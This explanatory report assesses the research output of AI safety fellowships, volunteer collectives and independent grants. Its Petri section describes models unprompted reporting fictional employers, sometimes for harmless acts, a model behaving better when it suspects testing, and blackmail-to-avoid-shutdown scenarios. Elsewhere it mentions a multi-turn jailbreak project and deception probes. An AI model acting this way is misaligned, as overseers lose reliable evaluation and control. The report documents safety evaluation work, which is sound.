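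VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* attributes the study to the Anthropic Fellows Program. The study's authors came from Anthropic, two universities, Truthful AI and Constellation, which handles the program's applications and runs its Berkeley workspace. The method's averaging step closely resembles contrastive activation addition, an earlier method that four MATS fellows in the Winter 2023 cohort helped develop.

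A 2026 paper from people in both MATS and the Anthropic program extended this research from single traits, the focus of persona vectors, to a model's whole default character. According to Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, the researchers mapped the range of characters that several open models can adopt and located the usual helpful assistant among them. They linked assistant-like behavior to a particular pattern of neural activity. This could help explain why a normally polite and professional model sometimes slips into another character and, for example, encourages a user's delusions.

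### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), software that automates most of the work of testing how AI models behave. Without such a tool, a researcher who wants to know whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down has to invent a company, write its emails, build software for the model to use and read the resulting conversations.

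The researcher writes a short description of the situation to test, called a seed instruction. An AI model, the auditor, then talks to the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores each conversation for deception, flattery and other behavior, so the researcher can read the most worrying ones first.

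In a pilot, Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues applied Petri to 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri open source auditing* reports average scores for misaligned behavior from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. This ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic developed both the test and the best-scoring model. Anthropic also acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better than it otherwise would.

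Independently of the ranking, the pilot found that several models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked. The researchers varied the scenarios to find out why. Models were much less likely to report wrongdoing when their instructions gave them little freedom to act on their own. GPT-5's average score for this behavior, for example, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models even tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers suggested that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story instead of weighing the harm.

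Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a second version, designed to make the tests harder to recognize. The researchers rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested, by a median of 47%. But the rewritten scenarios also placed temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material, and some models missed them. A lower score for acting without being asked may therefore mean only that a model didn't notice the opportunity.

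The new version also used auditor models from two companies and judges from three, which reduces the worry about Anthropic grading itself. It added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Each model went through every scenario with both auditors, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 conversations, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results.

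People outside the fellowships also use Petri. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an early version to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since then, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. Few fellowship projects have such clear evidence of practical use, most of which would not show up in a citation count.

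The order of the author list suggests that junior researchers built much of Petri under the guidance of Anthropic staff. In machine learning, the first author usually does most of the hands-on work and the last usually supervises it. Kai Fronsdal, the first author, had been a MATS fellow in 2024, and MATS names another of the eight authors, Isha Gupta, as its fellow on the project. The last two authors, Sara Price and Samuel Bowman, are on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for fellows, and MATS has also listed Bowman as a mentor. The basic approach came at least partly from Anthropic, which had already used automated auditors to examine its Claude 4 models.

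### Governance and forecasting

Policy fellows are harder to assess by counting papers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs fellowships of about three months. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 36 people, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 16. Neither gives a total for publications that could be compared with the figures from MATS and Anthropic.

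Even a total would be hard to interpret. GovAI says some fellows used the time to extend their previous work, so the fellowship is only partly responsible for the resulting papers. Fellows who finished in August have also had little time to publish. A policy researcher's most useful product might be a memo to an official that nobody will cite.

MATS's work on strategy and forecasting has the same problem. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) built the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model of when AI might surpass human abilities and how quickly it would then advance. Two of the four authors were MATS fellows. The model follows up the forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. The team published it as a website and acknowledged that such predictions require a lot of intuition and guesswork. A website may be more useful than a paper to people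 who want to change or dispute the assumptions, but it is less likely to attract many citations.

### Dividing the credit

At least four parties can claim a share of a fellowship paper: the fellow who did the work, the mentor who guided it, the program that brought them together and, in many cases, the company that supplied the question. Publication totals give each of them full credit, which inflates the combined numbers. For example, Anthropic credited both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program when it announced the second version of Petri, so adding the two programs' outputs would count Petri twice. The same is true of the 2026 paper on models' default character.

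One simple correction is to divide each paper equally among its authors. The most cited paper on the Winter 2023 list, a study of sycophancy in AI assistants, has 757 citations and 19 authors, one of whom was a MATS fellow. Her share would be about 40 citations. The same calculation for all eight papers on the list gives these results:

| | Full credit | Fellows' equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8 | 2.6 |
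| Citations | 2,554 | about 810 |

Equal shares are too crude, though, because authors rarely do equal amounts of work. Fellows are first authors on four of the eight Winter 2023 papers and 14 of the 19 Winter 2024 papers. They probably deserve more than an equal share of the credit for those 18 papers and may deserve less for some others. MATS also lists RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, among its Summer 2024 research. One of RE-Bench's 23 authors was a fellow, but the author list is mostly alphabetical, so his position in it doesn't show how much he did.

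Author lists are also weak evidence of where an idea came from. An Anthropic mentor may have pitched a project with a clear plan for the experiment, which a staff member might otherwise have carried out a few months later. The author list could be identical if the plan was vague and the fellow did most of the thinking.

Sometimes another group would have produced much the same result anyway. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes a project that Jack Lindsey mentored in the Anthropic program in May 2025. The researchers stopped after learning that OpenAI had done similar work. If they had finished first, the paper would have added to the program's total, but the field would have gained little beyond having the result sooner.

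### Measuring what fellowships add

To find out how much research the fellowships add, someone would have to estimate what fellows and mentors would have published without them.

Applicants who narrowly missed a place are a natural comparison group for fellows. In Summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, half as many as received offers. In 2028, MATS could check how many people in each group had published. Mentors preferred those who got offers, so the comparison would need to allow for differences in ability. One obvious adjustment would be for earlier publications, because the selection analysis found that they helped predict whether applicants would publish after the program.

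A single cohort would probably be too small. Suppose 70% of the people with offers published, compared with 55% of those on the waiting list. The margin of error on that 15-point difference would also be about 15 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. Combining three cohorts of the same size would reduce the margin to about 9 points. MATS could collect that many applicants within a year, though it would still have to wait for them to publish.

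This comparison would show whether MATS helps fellows publish, but not whether it increases the total amount of research. A mentor who spends several hours a week on fellows has less time for other work. If a mentor publishes four papers in a year with fellows but would have published three without them, the fellows have added one paper, even if their names are on all four.

The most direct test would therefore compare the same mentors' output in periods with and without fellows. It should include every paper the mentors wrote, with or without fellows, and allow a year or more for work to appear. The closest thing to a baseline so far is Anthropic's statement, when it launched its program, that its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Roughly 130 fellows have published work through the program in the less than two years since. If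 three fellows shared each paper, that would be about 25 papers a year, or twice the earlier rate. But the company's research staff may have grown a lot since then, and the baseline leaves out papers that staff wrote without outsiders.

Timing could also bias a comparison of the same mentor's output in years with and without fellows. Researchers may take on fellows when they have more ideas than they can pursue, and skip a round when they are changing jobs or finishing a large project. They would then publish more in the years with fellows even if the fellows contributed nothing. MATS could reduce this problem by comparing mentors it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Both groups wanted fellows at the same time and should otherwise be similar, so if the accepted mentors' total output then rose faster, the fellows would be the most likely reason.

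## What have volunteer collectives and part-time programs produced?

EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers from its research and over 100 million downloads of its models. Unpaid volunteers with jobs or studies elsewhere produced its best-known early work. AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Apart Research also rely largely on people's spare time, but their main aim is to train newcomers, and their research output is smaller and harder to count.

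### How EleutherAI's volunteers worked

According to Phang and colleagues, most of EleutherAI's first members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields rather than machine-learning academics. They communicated almost entirely in text channels that anyone could read and search, so newcomers could catch up on old discussions and people in distant time zones could work together. New projects usually grew out of a recent paper or a question left over from earlier work, and some got their own channels. Members who looked in on a project out of curiosity sometimes stayed to help, and some people with no research experience became core contributors or project leaders within weeks.

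Besides CoreWeave, EleutherAI's donors included the cloud company Lambda Labs, Google's TPU Research Cloud, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Donors could also benefit commercially. CoreWeave built a cluster of processors for GPT-NeoX-20B and offered the finished model through a new online service a week before the public could download it.

The training run was partly improvised, by EleutherAI's own account. A global chip shortage delayed it for months, and the volunteers then needed two weeks to get the cluster's unfamiliar network working. They wanted to keep every checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) but started without enough storage. They planned to move the files by hand before space ran out, but they forgot more than once, and the run crashed. The model was still improving after one pass through the training text, so they extended training from about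 300 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They had also promised a release date, and wrote the paper in the final week. A bug in the code that merged the model's files lowered its scores on standard tests, so the announcement reported that the model did worse than a smaller competitor. The paper had the correct numbers, but EleutherAI kept hearing from people who thought the model was a disappointment.

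Phang and colleagues admit to two problems besides unreliable volunteers. The first was that anyone could take an idea from the server and publish it without credit, and a well-funded laboratory could often finish the work faster. EleutherAI accepted this as a consequence of openness, though it sometimes used blog posts and tweets to show that it had found something first. The second was that it had no way to screen public discussion for information that could do harm. It reviewed its major releases for such risks but relied on members' judgment for everything else.

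### What its releases let others do

EleutherAI's early products were substitutes for things that large companies kept private. Biderman, who leads the organization, said in a statement to the US Senate that its founders thought OpenAI was holding back research on the technology's limitations and biases by not releasing GPT-3.

The Pile, released at the end of 2020, is an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. It saved other groups the work of assembling their own. It also lets researchers look up what text a model was trained on, which they need to know to tell whether the model is reasoning or repeating its training data.

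GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. OpenAI's customers could send text to GPT-3 and read the reply, but people who downloaded GPT-NeoX-20B could also examine its internal activity or train it further.

EleutherAI's Pythia models, first released in December 2022, let researchers study how a model changes as it learns. The original set ranged from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, and EleutherAI supplied the checkpoints and the order in which the models read their training data. Researchers can use these to find out when a model picks up a bias or memorizes a passage, and whether larger models do so earlier. One project in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) used a related set of models to study subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits that Cloud and colleagues found in GPT-4.1. Participants were to test whether the transfer depends on the order in which the models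 read their data. Outsiders couldn't run that experiment on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI hasn't released its training data.

There wasn't always demand for this kind of access. EleutherAI had offered the GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. Pythia, which EleutherAI designed for studying training, attracted much more interest, and two papers cited it within a week.

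The Evaluation Harness is software that gives different models the same tests in the same way. If two groups test their models even slightly differently, the worse model could easily score higher. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, researchers can score a model by whether it favors the letter of the correct answer, such as "C", or by whether it favors the text of that answer. EleutherAI found that switching from the letter to the text raised scores about as much as expanding a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

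EleutherAI's recent safety work addresses a risk of releasing models for download, as EleutherAI itself does. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and ban abusive users. Once people can download the model, they can remove the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. EleutherAI is therefore looking for safeguards that still work after outsiders have inspected and retrained a model. It also runs an accelerator on this subject with FAR.AI, which focuses on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This is probably because it is harder to teach a model a dangerous ability it never learned than to bring back one it was only trained not to use.

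The total of 200 papers needs the same caution as the fellowships' totals. EleutherAI lets volunteers on projects it organizes list it as their affiliation. EleutherAI and the safety organization Apollo Research both had a reasonable claim to one well-known paper on sparse autoencoders (tools for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts). Biderman counted it as EleutherAI's work, and a reader objected that people at Apollo had done most of it. Biderman replied that the project had moved to an EleutherAI channel and that three of the five authors had chosen the EleutherAI affiliation.

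### From volunteers to paid staff

After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, EleutherAI was quiet for months, and some members wondered whether the group was finished. Leahy and Black had left to start Conjecture, an alignment company. Gao went to OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the people who worked on image generation. Most of those who stayed joined projects organized elsewhere, which gave others less reason to come back.

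The leaders blamed the lack of pay. Leahy had found that people wouldn't do boring work for free. Biderman saw that EleutherAI was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to keep working for nothing. Many contributors also had 40-hour-a-week jobs. In the second half of 2022, Biderman started new projects on the public server and helped core members find funding to work on them part-time, with support from Stability AI. The non-profit institute followed in early 2023.

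Pay was probably not the only reason for the lull. EleutherAI had set out to give the public access to large language models, and other groups were now doing that too. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from being the largest freely available language model to being tied for sixth largest. Leahy also wanted to keep some research confidential, which would have been difficult on an open server.

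Still, EleutherAI's record suggests that volunteers were better at starting projects than at finishing them, but could do a lot when somebody else had time to keep a project going. Members built VQGAN-CLIP, a popular image generator, in spring 2021 but took about a year to write the paper. Work on the Tuned Lens, a method for reading a model's intermediate predictions, stalled in 2022 when one of its developers started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose later picked it up and turned it into several new projects, with computing power and volunteers from EleutherAI.

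### Do open models speed up AI?

Some people who worry about AI object that EleutherAI's work helps developers build more powerful systems. Leahy applied to the LTFF for EleutherAI funding, but the fund declined. Someone who took part in the decision later wrote that it declined because most of the work looked like capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful, but that it was interested in supporting alignment research by some of the same people. Open Philanthropy later recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's safety research on interpretability.

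EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* answers the objection with three arguments:

- **Safety researchers need large models.** Some abilities appear only at a large scale, and researchers can't study a model's internals without access to it. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so a similar model was a fairly safe one to learn from.
- **The secret was already out.** OpenAI's paper had shown that GPT-3 was simple to build for anyone with enough money. EleutherAI put more than 99% of the damage down to that paper, and pointed out that several companies had since trained large models of their own.
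- **Secrecy wouldn't stop disinformation.** Propagandists already had cheap alternatives such as troll farms, so society needed to study the threat and develop defenses.

EleutherAI also ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do. Leahy has said that the group never believed in releasing everything, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries.

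The second argument has some outside support. *Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis of the period, notes that openly published models similar to GPT-3 arrived more than two years after OpenAI publicized GPT-3. By then, Google and DeepMind had built better models, and they didn't seem to benefit from the open ones.

But others besides the leading companies could also speed up AI. A contributor to the discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* says open models matter more if today's models need only the right supporting software to become far more capable, because releasing them lets many more people look for that software cheaply. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the risks of open models against their value to safety researchers outside the companies, and finds that the risks grow as models become more capable.

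On this evidence, EleutherAI's own models probably did little to speed up AI, since they were well behind the best private models when they came out. There is a stronger case that its datasets and training tools sped it up. Phang and colleagues reported that many language-modeling groups used the Pile, which can help start-ups train commercial models as well as help safety researchers train models to study. It is hard to say how much time the Pile saved those groups, or whether they would have used other data without it.

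### A summer program without a budget

By 2025, many people with no research experience were joining EleutherAI's server and offering to help, but the group had no good way to put them to work. It organized the Summer of Open AI Research that August, at short notice and with no budget. Researchers from EleutherAI and other organizations proposed 12 projects.

EleutherAI expected about 100 applications, received more than 500, and accepted 142 people. Two of the twelve projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants (70%) were still active at the end. Some kept working for months afterward. By the following May, at least four papers had been accepted at conference workshops, and a few more had been submitted. Other projects produced a software package or a website.

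Only one of the four papers had a clear connection to safety. Its two authors used persona vectors, the method that Chen and colleagues developed in the Anthropic program, to reduce false statements by language models. The other three papers were about continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio for models that process both sound and text, and the poor spatial understanding of models that combine images and text. The unpublished projects may have had a different mix of topics, since the original 12 included work on interpretability and safety.

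The four papers have 27 authors in total, some of whom may be mentors, so at most about a quarter of those who finished had a listed paper. For most of the participants involved, it was their first publication, which was a large part of the program's purpose. The program returned in 2026 as five weeks of online projects that require 6 to 30 hours a week. EleutherAI expected fewer people to finish this time.

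### AI Safety Camp

The camp held its first edition on Gran Canaria. It now runs online for three months, and the people who propose the projects also lead them.

AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* describes the schedule. Would-be research leads apply in September, and the organizers give feedback on every proposal, which they consider the program's biggest bottleneck. In November, other people apply to join the projects they like. Each lead interviews applicants and chooses a team, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April. The camp expects 10 hours a week from each member, or about 130 hours in total.

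The ninth edition, in early 2024, had 130 participants on 26 projects. The organizers later gave a total of 159, which probably includes the research leads. Two people ran the whole program. The 11th edition, from January to April 2026, had 27 public projects, ranging from work on the inner workings of models to a campaign against superintelligence.

The results of the tenth edition vary just as widely. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists these, among others:

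- One team invented toy worlds with random scientific laws and asked language models to work the laws out. The leading models could form and test hypotheses, but not reliably.
- Another tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They did about as well as a second language model that judged the text, which matched a finding that Apollo Research reached at about the same time.
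- A third automated the kind of jailbreak that unfolds over several messages. It worked better than single-message attacks on every model the team tried.
- A team of 23 studied how models process numerical data over time and reported only preliminary results.
- A team investigating the errors of sparse autoencoders got inconclusive results from one experiment and got stuck on another.

Fellowships rarely advertise projects that got stuck, so the camp's list probably gives a more honest picture of what beginners' research is like.

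The camp's publication record has drawn criticism. When AI Safety Camp (2024) warned that it might close for lack of money, the researcher Thomas Kwa looked at the papers it credited to its projects. Only two were from after 2021, one in what Kwa considered a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. A former participant and donor replied that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so the rate had not fallen much. Linsefors said that the camp's main benefit was the skills people gained, and that many alumni had published work that wasn't on the list.

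Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the LTFF, gave a different reason for turning it down. Habryka thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps but was unexcited by almost all the new research leads and their projects. Linsefors defended the choice of leads, arguing that well-known mentors are scarce and that the camp can grow by accepting capable people nobody has heard of, who only have to plan and run one project. Both points could be true, since a camp that takes more chances on unknown leads will probably have more weak projects. The organizers now seem to accept part of the criticism, as they said in their appeal for money for a 12th edition that they would examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously.

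Arb Research, a consultancy the camp hired to assess its impact, traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. It found that 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication. The report gives the second figure as 48.5%, but 48 of 101 is 47.5%. Some of this work predates the camp. Arb also found that 21 people had published nothing in the field before the camp but did so afterward, not counting their camp project or its sequels. Arb did not try to judge the quality of the work.

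Grants are another sign of whether a project was worth continuing. According to AI Safety Camp, projects that started there later received $1.4 million in grants. About 65% of that went to two of the 11 projects it lists, one on policy proposals for high-risk AI and the other on whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe.

### SPAR and Apart Research

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, resembles AI Safety Camp but generally looks for more experienced people to run its projects. SPAR says project leaders should have about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and they commit 2 to 10 hours a week. In SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants commit 5 to 20 hours a week and present their work to safety organizations at the end of three months.

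SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16. SPAR listed 137 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, the UK's AI Security Institute and many other places. It called the round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship.

SPAR's announcements list planned projects but don't include the number of papers that resulted. Some of the work appears to have continued. One spring 2026 project built on an earlier group's attempt to measure how well AI agents understand their own situation. A project in EleutherAI's 2026 summer program built on exploratory work by SPAR's spring participants on steering a model's behavior before further training. The programs also share people. Diogo Cruz and Shivam Raval both worked on AI Safety Camp projects in 2025 and were SPAR mentors a year later.

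Apart Research runs weekend hackathons, and teams submit a short research report at the end. According to its *Blogpost Studio Application*, a team that wants to continue expands its report into a blog post, which staff review. Successful teams spend four to six weeks in the Studio developing a full research proposal. The best proposals lead to a remote fellowship of four to six months.

By November 2025, Apart Research had attracted more than 5,000 participants to 45 hackathons and received 485 reports. It had supported 105 fellows, who produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. The best known is DarkBench, a test of whether chatbots manipulate their users. It earned a talk at ICLR 2025, as did only the top 1.8% of accepted papers. Another paper criticized the cybersecurity tests that Meta used on its Llama models.

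Apart Research doesn't say how many hackathon reports became papers. If each of its 22 publications grew out of a different report, 4.5% of reports did. The true figure could be lower, because some fellows may have started new projects. In early 2026, Apart reported more than 6,000 participants at 55 events but still 22 papers, so papers per participant had fallen. That may only be because papers take months to write and publish.

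Some useful work from hackathons never becomes a paper. Apart says it helped create hundreds of tasks for METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do.

### Dropout, supervision and output

The summer program lost 30% of the people it accepted. Apart seems to have lost a larger share, since even if its teams averaged four people, 485 reports would account for fewer than 2,000 of its 5,000 participants. However, that 5,000 may include people who signed up and never came. *Running the Bogota hub* describes one site where the organizer counted attendance, and 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report. Apart also intends most people to leave after the early stages, so that it can spend its money on the best projects.

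Paying people may help keep them involved. AI Safety Camp says it offers stipends ($1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead) partly to secure commitment, but it can't always afford them.

The programs also differ in the supervision they offer. A MATS mentor may be a leading researcher but might spend only an hour a week with a fellow. AI Safety Camp requires its leads to have only some research experience, but they work on the project at least 10 hours a week. A beginner might get more help with code from the lead, but would probably get better advice from the MATS mentor on whether a question is worth asking.

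The table compares the number of papers with the number of people. The camp's figures are the eight papers Kwa examined and the 249 participants in Arb's survey calculation.

| Program | People | Papers | Papers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, to August 2026 | 631 | 215+ | 34 |
| Apart Research, fellows only | 105 | 22 | 21 |
| AI Safety Camp, to early 2024 | 249 | 8 | 3 |
| EleutherAI's 2025 summer program | 142 | 4+ | 3 |
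| Apart Research, all participants | 5,000+ | 22 | 0.4 |

Much of the gap between MATS and the camp comes from the time people spend. The main phase of MATS takes 400 hours (ten 40-hour weeks), which MATS estimates is about 40% of fellows' total time, so fellows average about 1,000 hours. They produced roughly 0.34 papers per 1,000 hours, compared with about 0.25 for the camp's participants, at 130 hours each. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by an alignment researcher who interviewed participants, puts the work at about a hundred hours, which would raise the camp's figure to 0.32.

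These rates are rough because the camp's schedule has changed over the years, its list of papers may be incomplete, and earlier MATS fellows had shorter extensions, so they spent fewer hours than this calculation assumes. The papers also aren't equivalent, since MATS's average 79 citations each and the summer program's four were all workshop papers. A few hundred extra hours may do more to make a paper useful to other researchers than to get it written.

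## What have grant-funded independent researchers produced?

Between 2017 and 2026, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to its parent organization. The average grant was about $42,000, and many went to individuals who wanted to do independent research. No program counts these researchers' papers the way MATS does for its fellows. The evidence of what they produced comes mainly from the fund's own write-ups, a 2021 review of its early grants and a few results that other researchers built on.

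### How an individual grant worked

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains 21 grants worth a total of $875,150. Applicants described what they wanted to do and why. The fund's managers voted independently and discussed the applications to reach a consensus, and the manager who most supported a grant usually wrote up the reasons. The Centre for Effective Altruism then had to approve each grant. It turned down one for $20,000 because the request didn't meet the Centre's legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor eventually funded it instead.

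Five of the 21 grants paid for independent research. Four were for $30,000 each and one was for $20,000, which together made up 16% of the money. Grantees had to spend the grant on the project they had proposed, but they were not obliged to fulfil the managers' hopes for it. Afterward, they sent the Centre a review of their work.

Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, received $30,000 to study AI forecasting and strategy. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended the grant, had read only a little of McCaslin's work and mainly wanted to give a promising researcher time to find the right place in the field. If McCaslin applied again in six months to continue solo research, Habryka planned to read much more of McCaslin's work first.

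The fund later grew quickly. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the departing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote that it had replaced three application rounds a year with rolling applications. It approved 34 of 211 applications (16%) in 2020 and 263 of 878 (30%) in the year to March 2023. Managers still generally worked on it for only 3 to 10 hours a week. By default, one manager evaluated each application and Bergal gave a second opinion. Bergal thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". It had also stopped requiring detailed public write-ups, so those from 2019 are especially useful.

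### A grant to study side effects

One of the most detailed write-ups is about Alex Turner, a third-year computer science PhD student who also received $30,000. Turner lived on a teaching assistantship and wanted one or more terms of funding to spend more time on alignment.

Turner was studying how to keep an AI system from causing large side effects. A system that someone has told to make paperclips, for example, should make a few thousand and not turn everything within reach into paperclips. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes any action that changes how well the system could pursue other goals. In simplified form:

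Adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could achieve some other goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. The number λ scales the penalty for side effects. Suppose an action earns a reward of 5 but changes the system's ability to pursue other goals by 4 on average. If λ is 1, the adjusted reward is 1. If λ is 2, it is −3, and the system would do better by taking no action, which earns 0. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it should also discourage a system from seizing resources it might find useful later.

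Habryka recommended the grant more because of how Turner worked than because of this idea. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked readers what to study, started on open problems before finishing the recommended background reading, and quickly made new contributions. But Habryka thought research on side effects was very unlikely to solve the central problems of alignment, and would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none if other researchers, whose judgment Habryka trusted, had not been enthusiastic.

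Turner later published the method and a related theory of why many different goals give an agent reason to seek power. The theory appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. It is hard to say how much of this depended on the grant, since Turner was already working on the problem and would have remained a PhD student without the grant.

Three of the independent researchers had more speculative plans, with grants for "deconfusion", which means clarifying basic concepts. Nikhil Kunapuli looked for lessons about AI safety in the way ecosystems survive mutations. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. David Girardo used neuroscience and several branches of mathematics to study how minds represent abstractions.

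Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended all three for nearly the same reasons. Their research seemed promising, and Zhu had learned a lot about AI safety from talking to each of them. Zhu had also co-founded a company with Srinivasan. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess the quality of their work.

Such personal judgment may be the best evidence for ideas this early, but it favors people the managers already know. A former manager wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that managers had little time, so they relied on their personal networks, and that the fund was much less likely to notice promising people outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities.

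### What happened to the early grants

Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), tried to find out how the grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out. At least two years had passed. Nuño Sempere worked alone, mostly by searching Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, and deliberately kept the searches short. Each grant then received one of five verdicts:

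| Verdict | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

The table leaves out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and the public version doesn't identify them. The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the review, had received one of the April 2019 grants, for $70,000.

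Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they account for about 40% of the money. If all six grants with very little information also succeeded, the share would be 17 of 23, or 74%. At least some of them may have, because when Sempere followed up on a few grants with little trace online, some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six were also larger than the others, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000, so the successful share of the money is even less certain.

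Sempere's summary nevertheless gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, possibly because it counts the five excluded grants as unsuccessful, which would give 39% of the grants and 33% of the money. Sempere found the rate disappointing, but noted that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes.

The verdicts depend on what one person thought each project should have achieved. A modest project that kept its promises could therefore score better than an ambitious one that fell short but taught other researchers something. They also say little about research in particular. Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, and neither was of a research grant:

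- Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, had received $39,000. The average audience per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, so this grant was more successful than expected.
- A community center in Moscow had received $50,000. Its organizer said that the grant had kept it going until 2020 and that it was now financially independent and running events online. This was as successful as expected.

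Sempere kept the rest private, partly to spare people whose research had come to nothing.

The review's most useful observation for funders is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than those who hadn't. This fits Habryka's reasons for backing Turner. But a fund that selects for prior work will mostly support people who could afford to start without pay.

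Bergal's reflections two years later are more favorable, though she was judging a fund she had led. She named seven standout grantees: Miles, MATS, the prediction site Manifold Markets, the interview podcast AXRP, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, and the researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy. Krueger was a university academic, so only Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, resembled a typical independent researcher. Some of the fund's greatest successes may therefore have been programs and media projects.

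### Two results that others built on

Two well-known results about the inner workings of neural networks came from people who were not employed to produce them. Neither was clearly funded by a grant, but both suggest which questions suit independent researchers.

The first is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described on LessWrong in August 2020. A language model such as GPT-2 processes text through a series of layers. Only after the last layer does it convert its activations into a score, or logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. nostalgebraist applied this final step to the activations after each earlier layer:

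Early guess after layer n = final conversion step applied to the activations after layer n

The model often had a plausible guess by the middle layers, and the later layers refined it. Anyone with a downloaded model could repeat the experiment because it required no further training.

The method works poorly on some models because their middle layers store information in a different form from the last layer. The Tuned Lens, the EleutherAI project that Nora Belrose revived, corrects for this by training a small translator for each layer. Chris Wendler and colleagues later used the logit lens on Llama 2 models working in languages other than English. They found that in the middle layers, the English version of the right word often scored higher than the version the model finally wrote.

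The second result is Neel Nanda's explanation of "grokking". Researchers at OpenAI had noticed that a small network trained on arithmetic may first memorize the examples and fail on new ones, then suddenly learn to solve new ones much later. Nanda, who had recently left Anthropic, worked out what happens inside such a network. He wrote the paper with Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith, who were also independent, and two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared at ICLR in 2023.

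Their network learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means that it starts again from 0 after reaching 112. This resembles adding hours on a clock, where four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network had found the same approach. It placed the numbers around circles and added them by rotation, using an identity familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

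Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far around the circle each step goes.

The researchers also found that the network builds this mechanism gradually, while it still relies on memorized answers. Its performance on new examples jumps only when it discards the memorized answers. A sudden ability may therefore have a gradual cause that researchers could detect in advance. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that similar networks sometimes learn a different method for the same task, so an explanation of one network may not hold for another.

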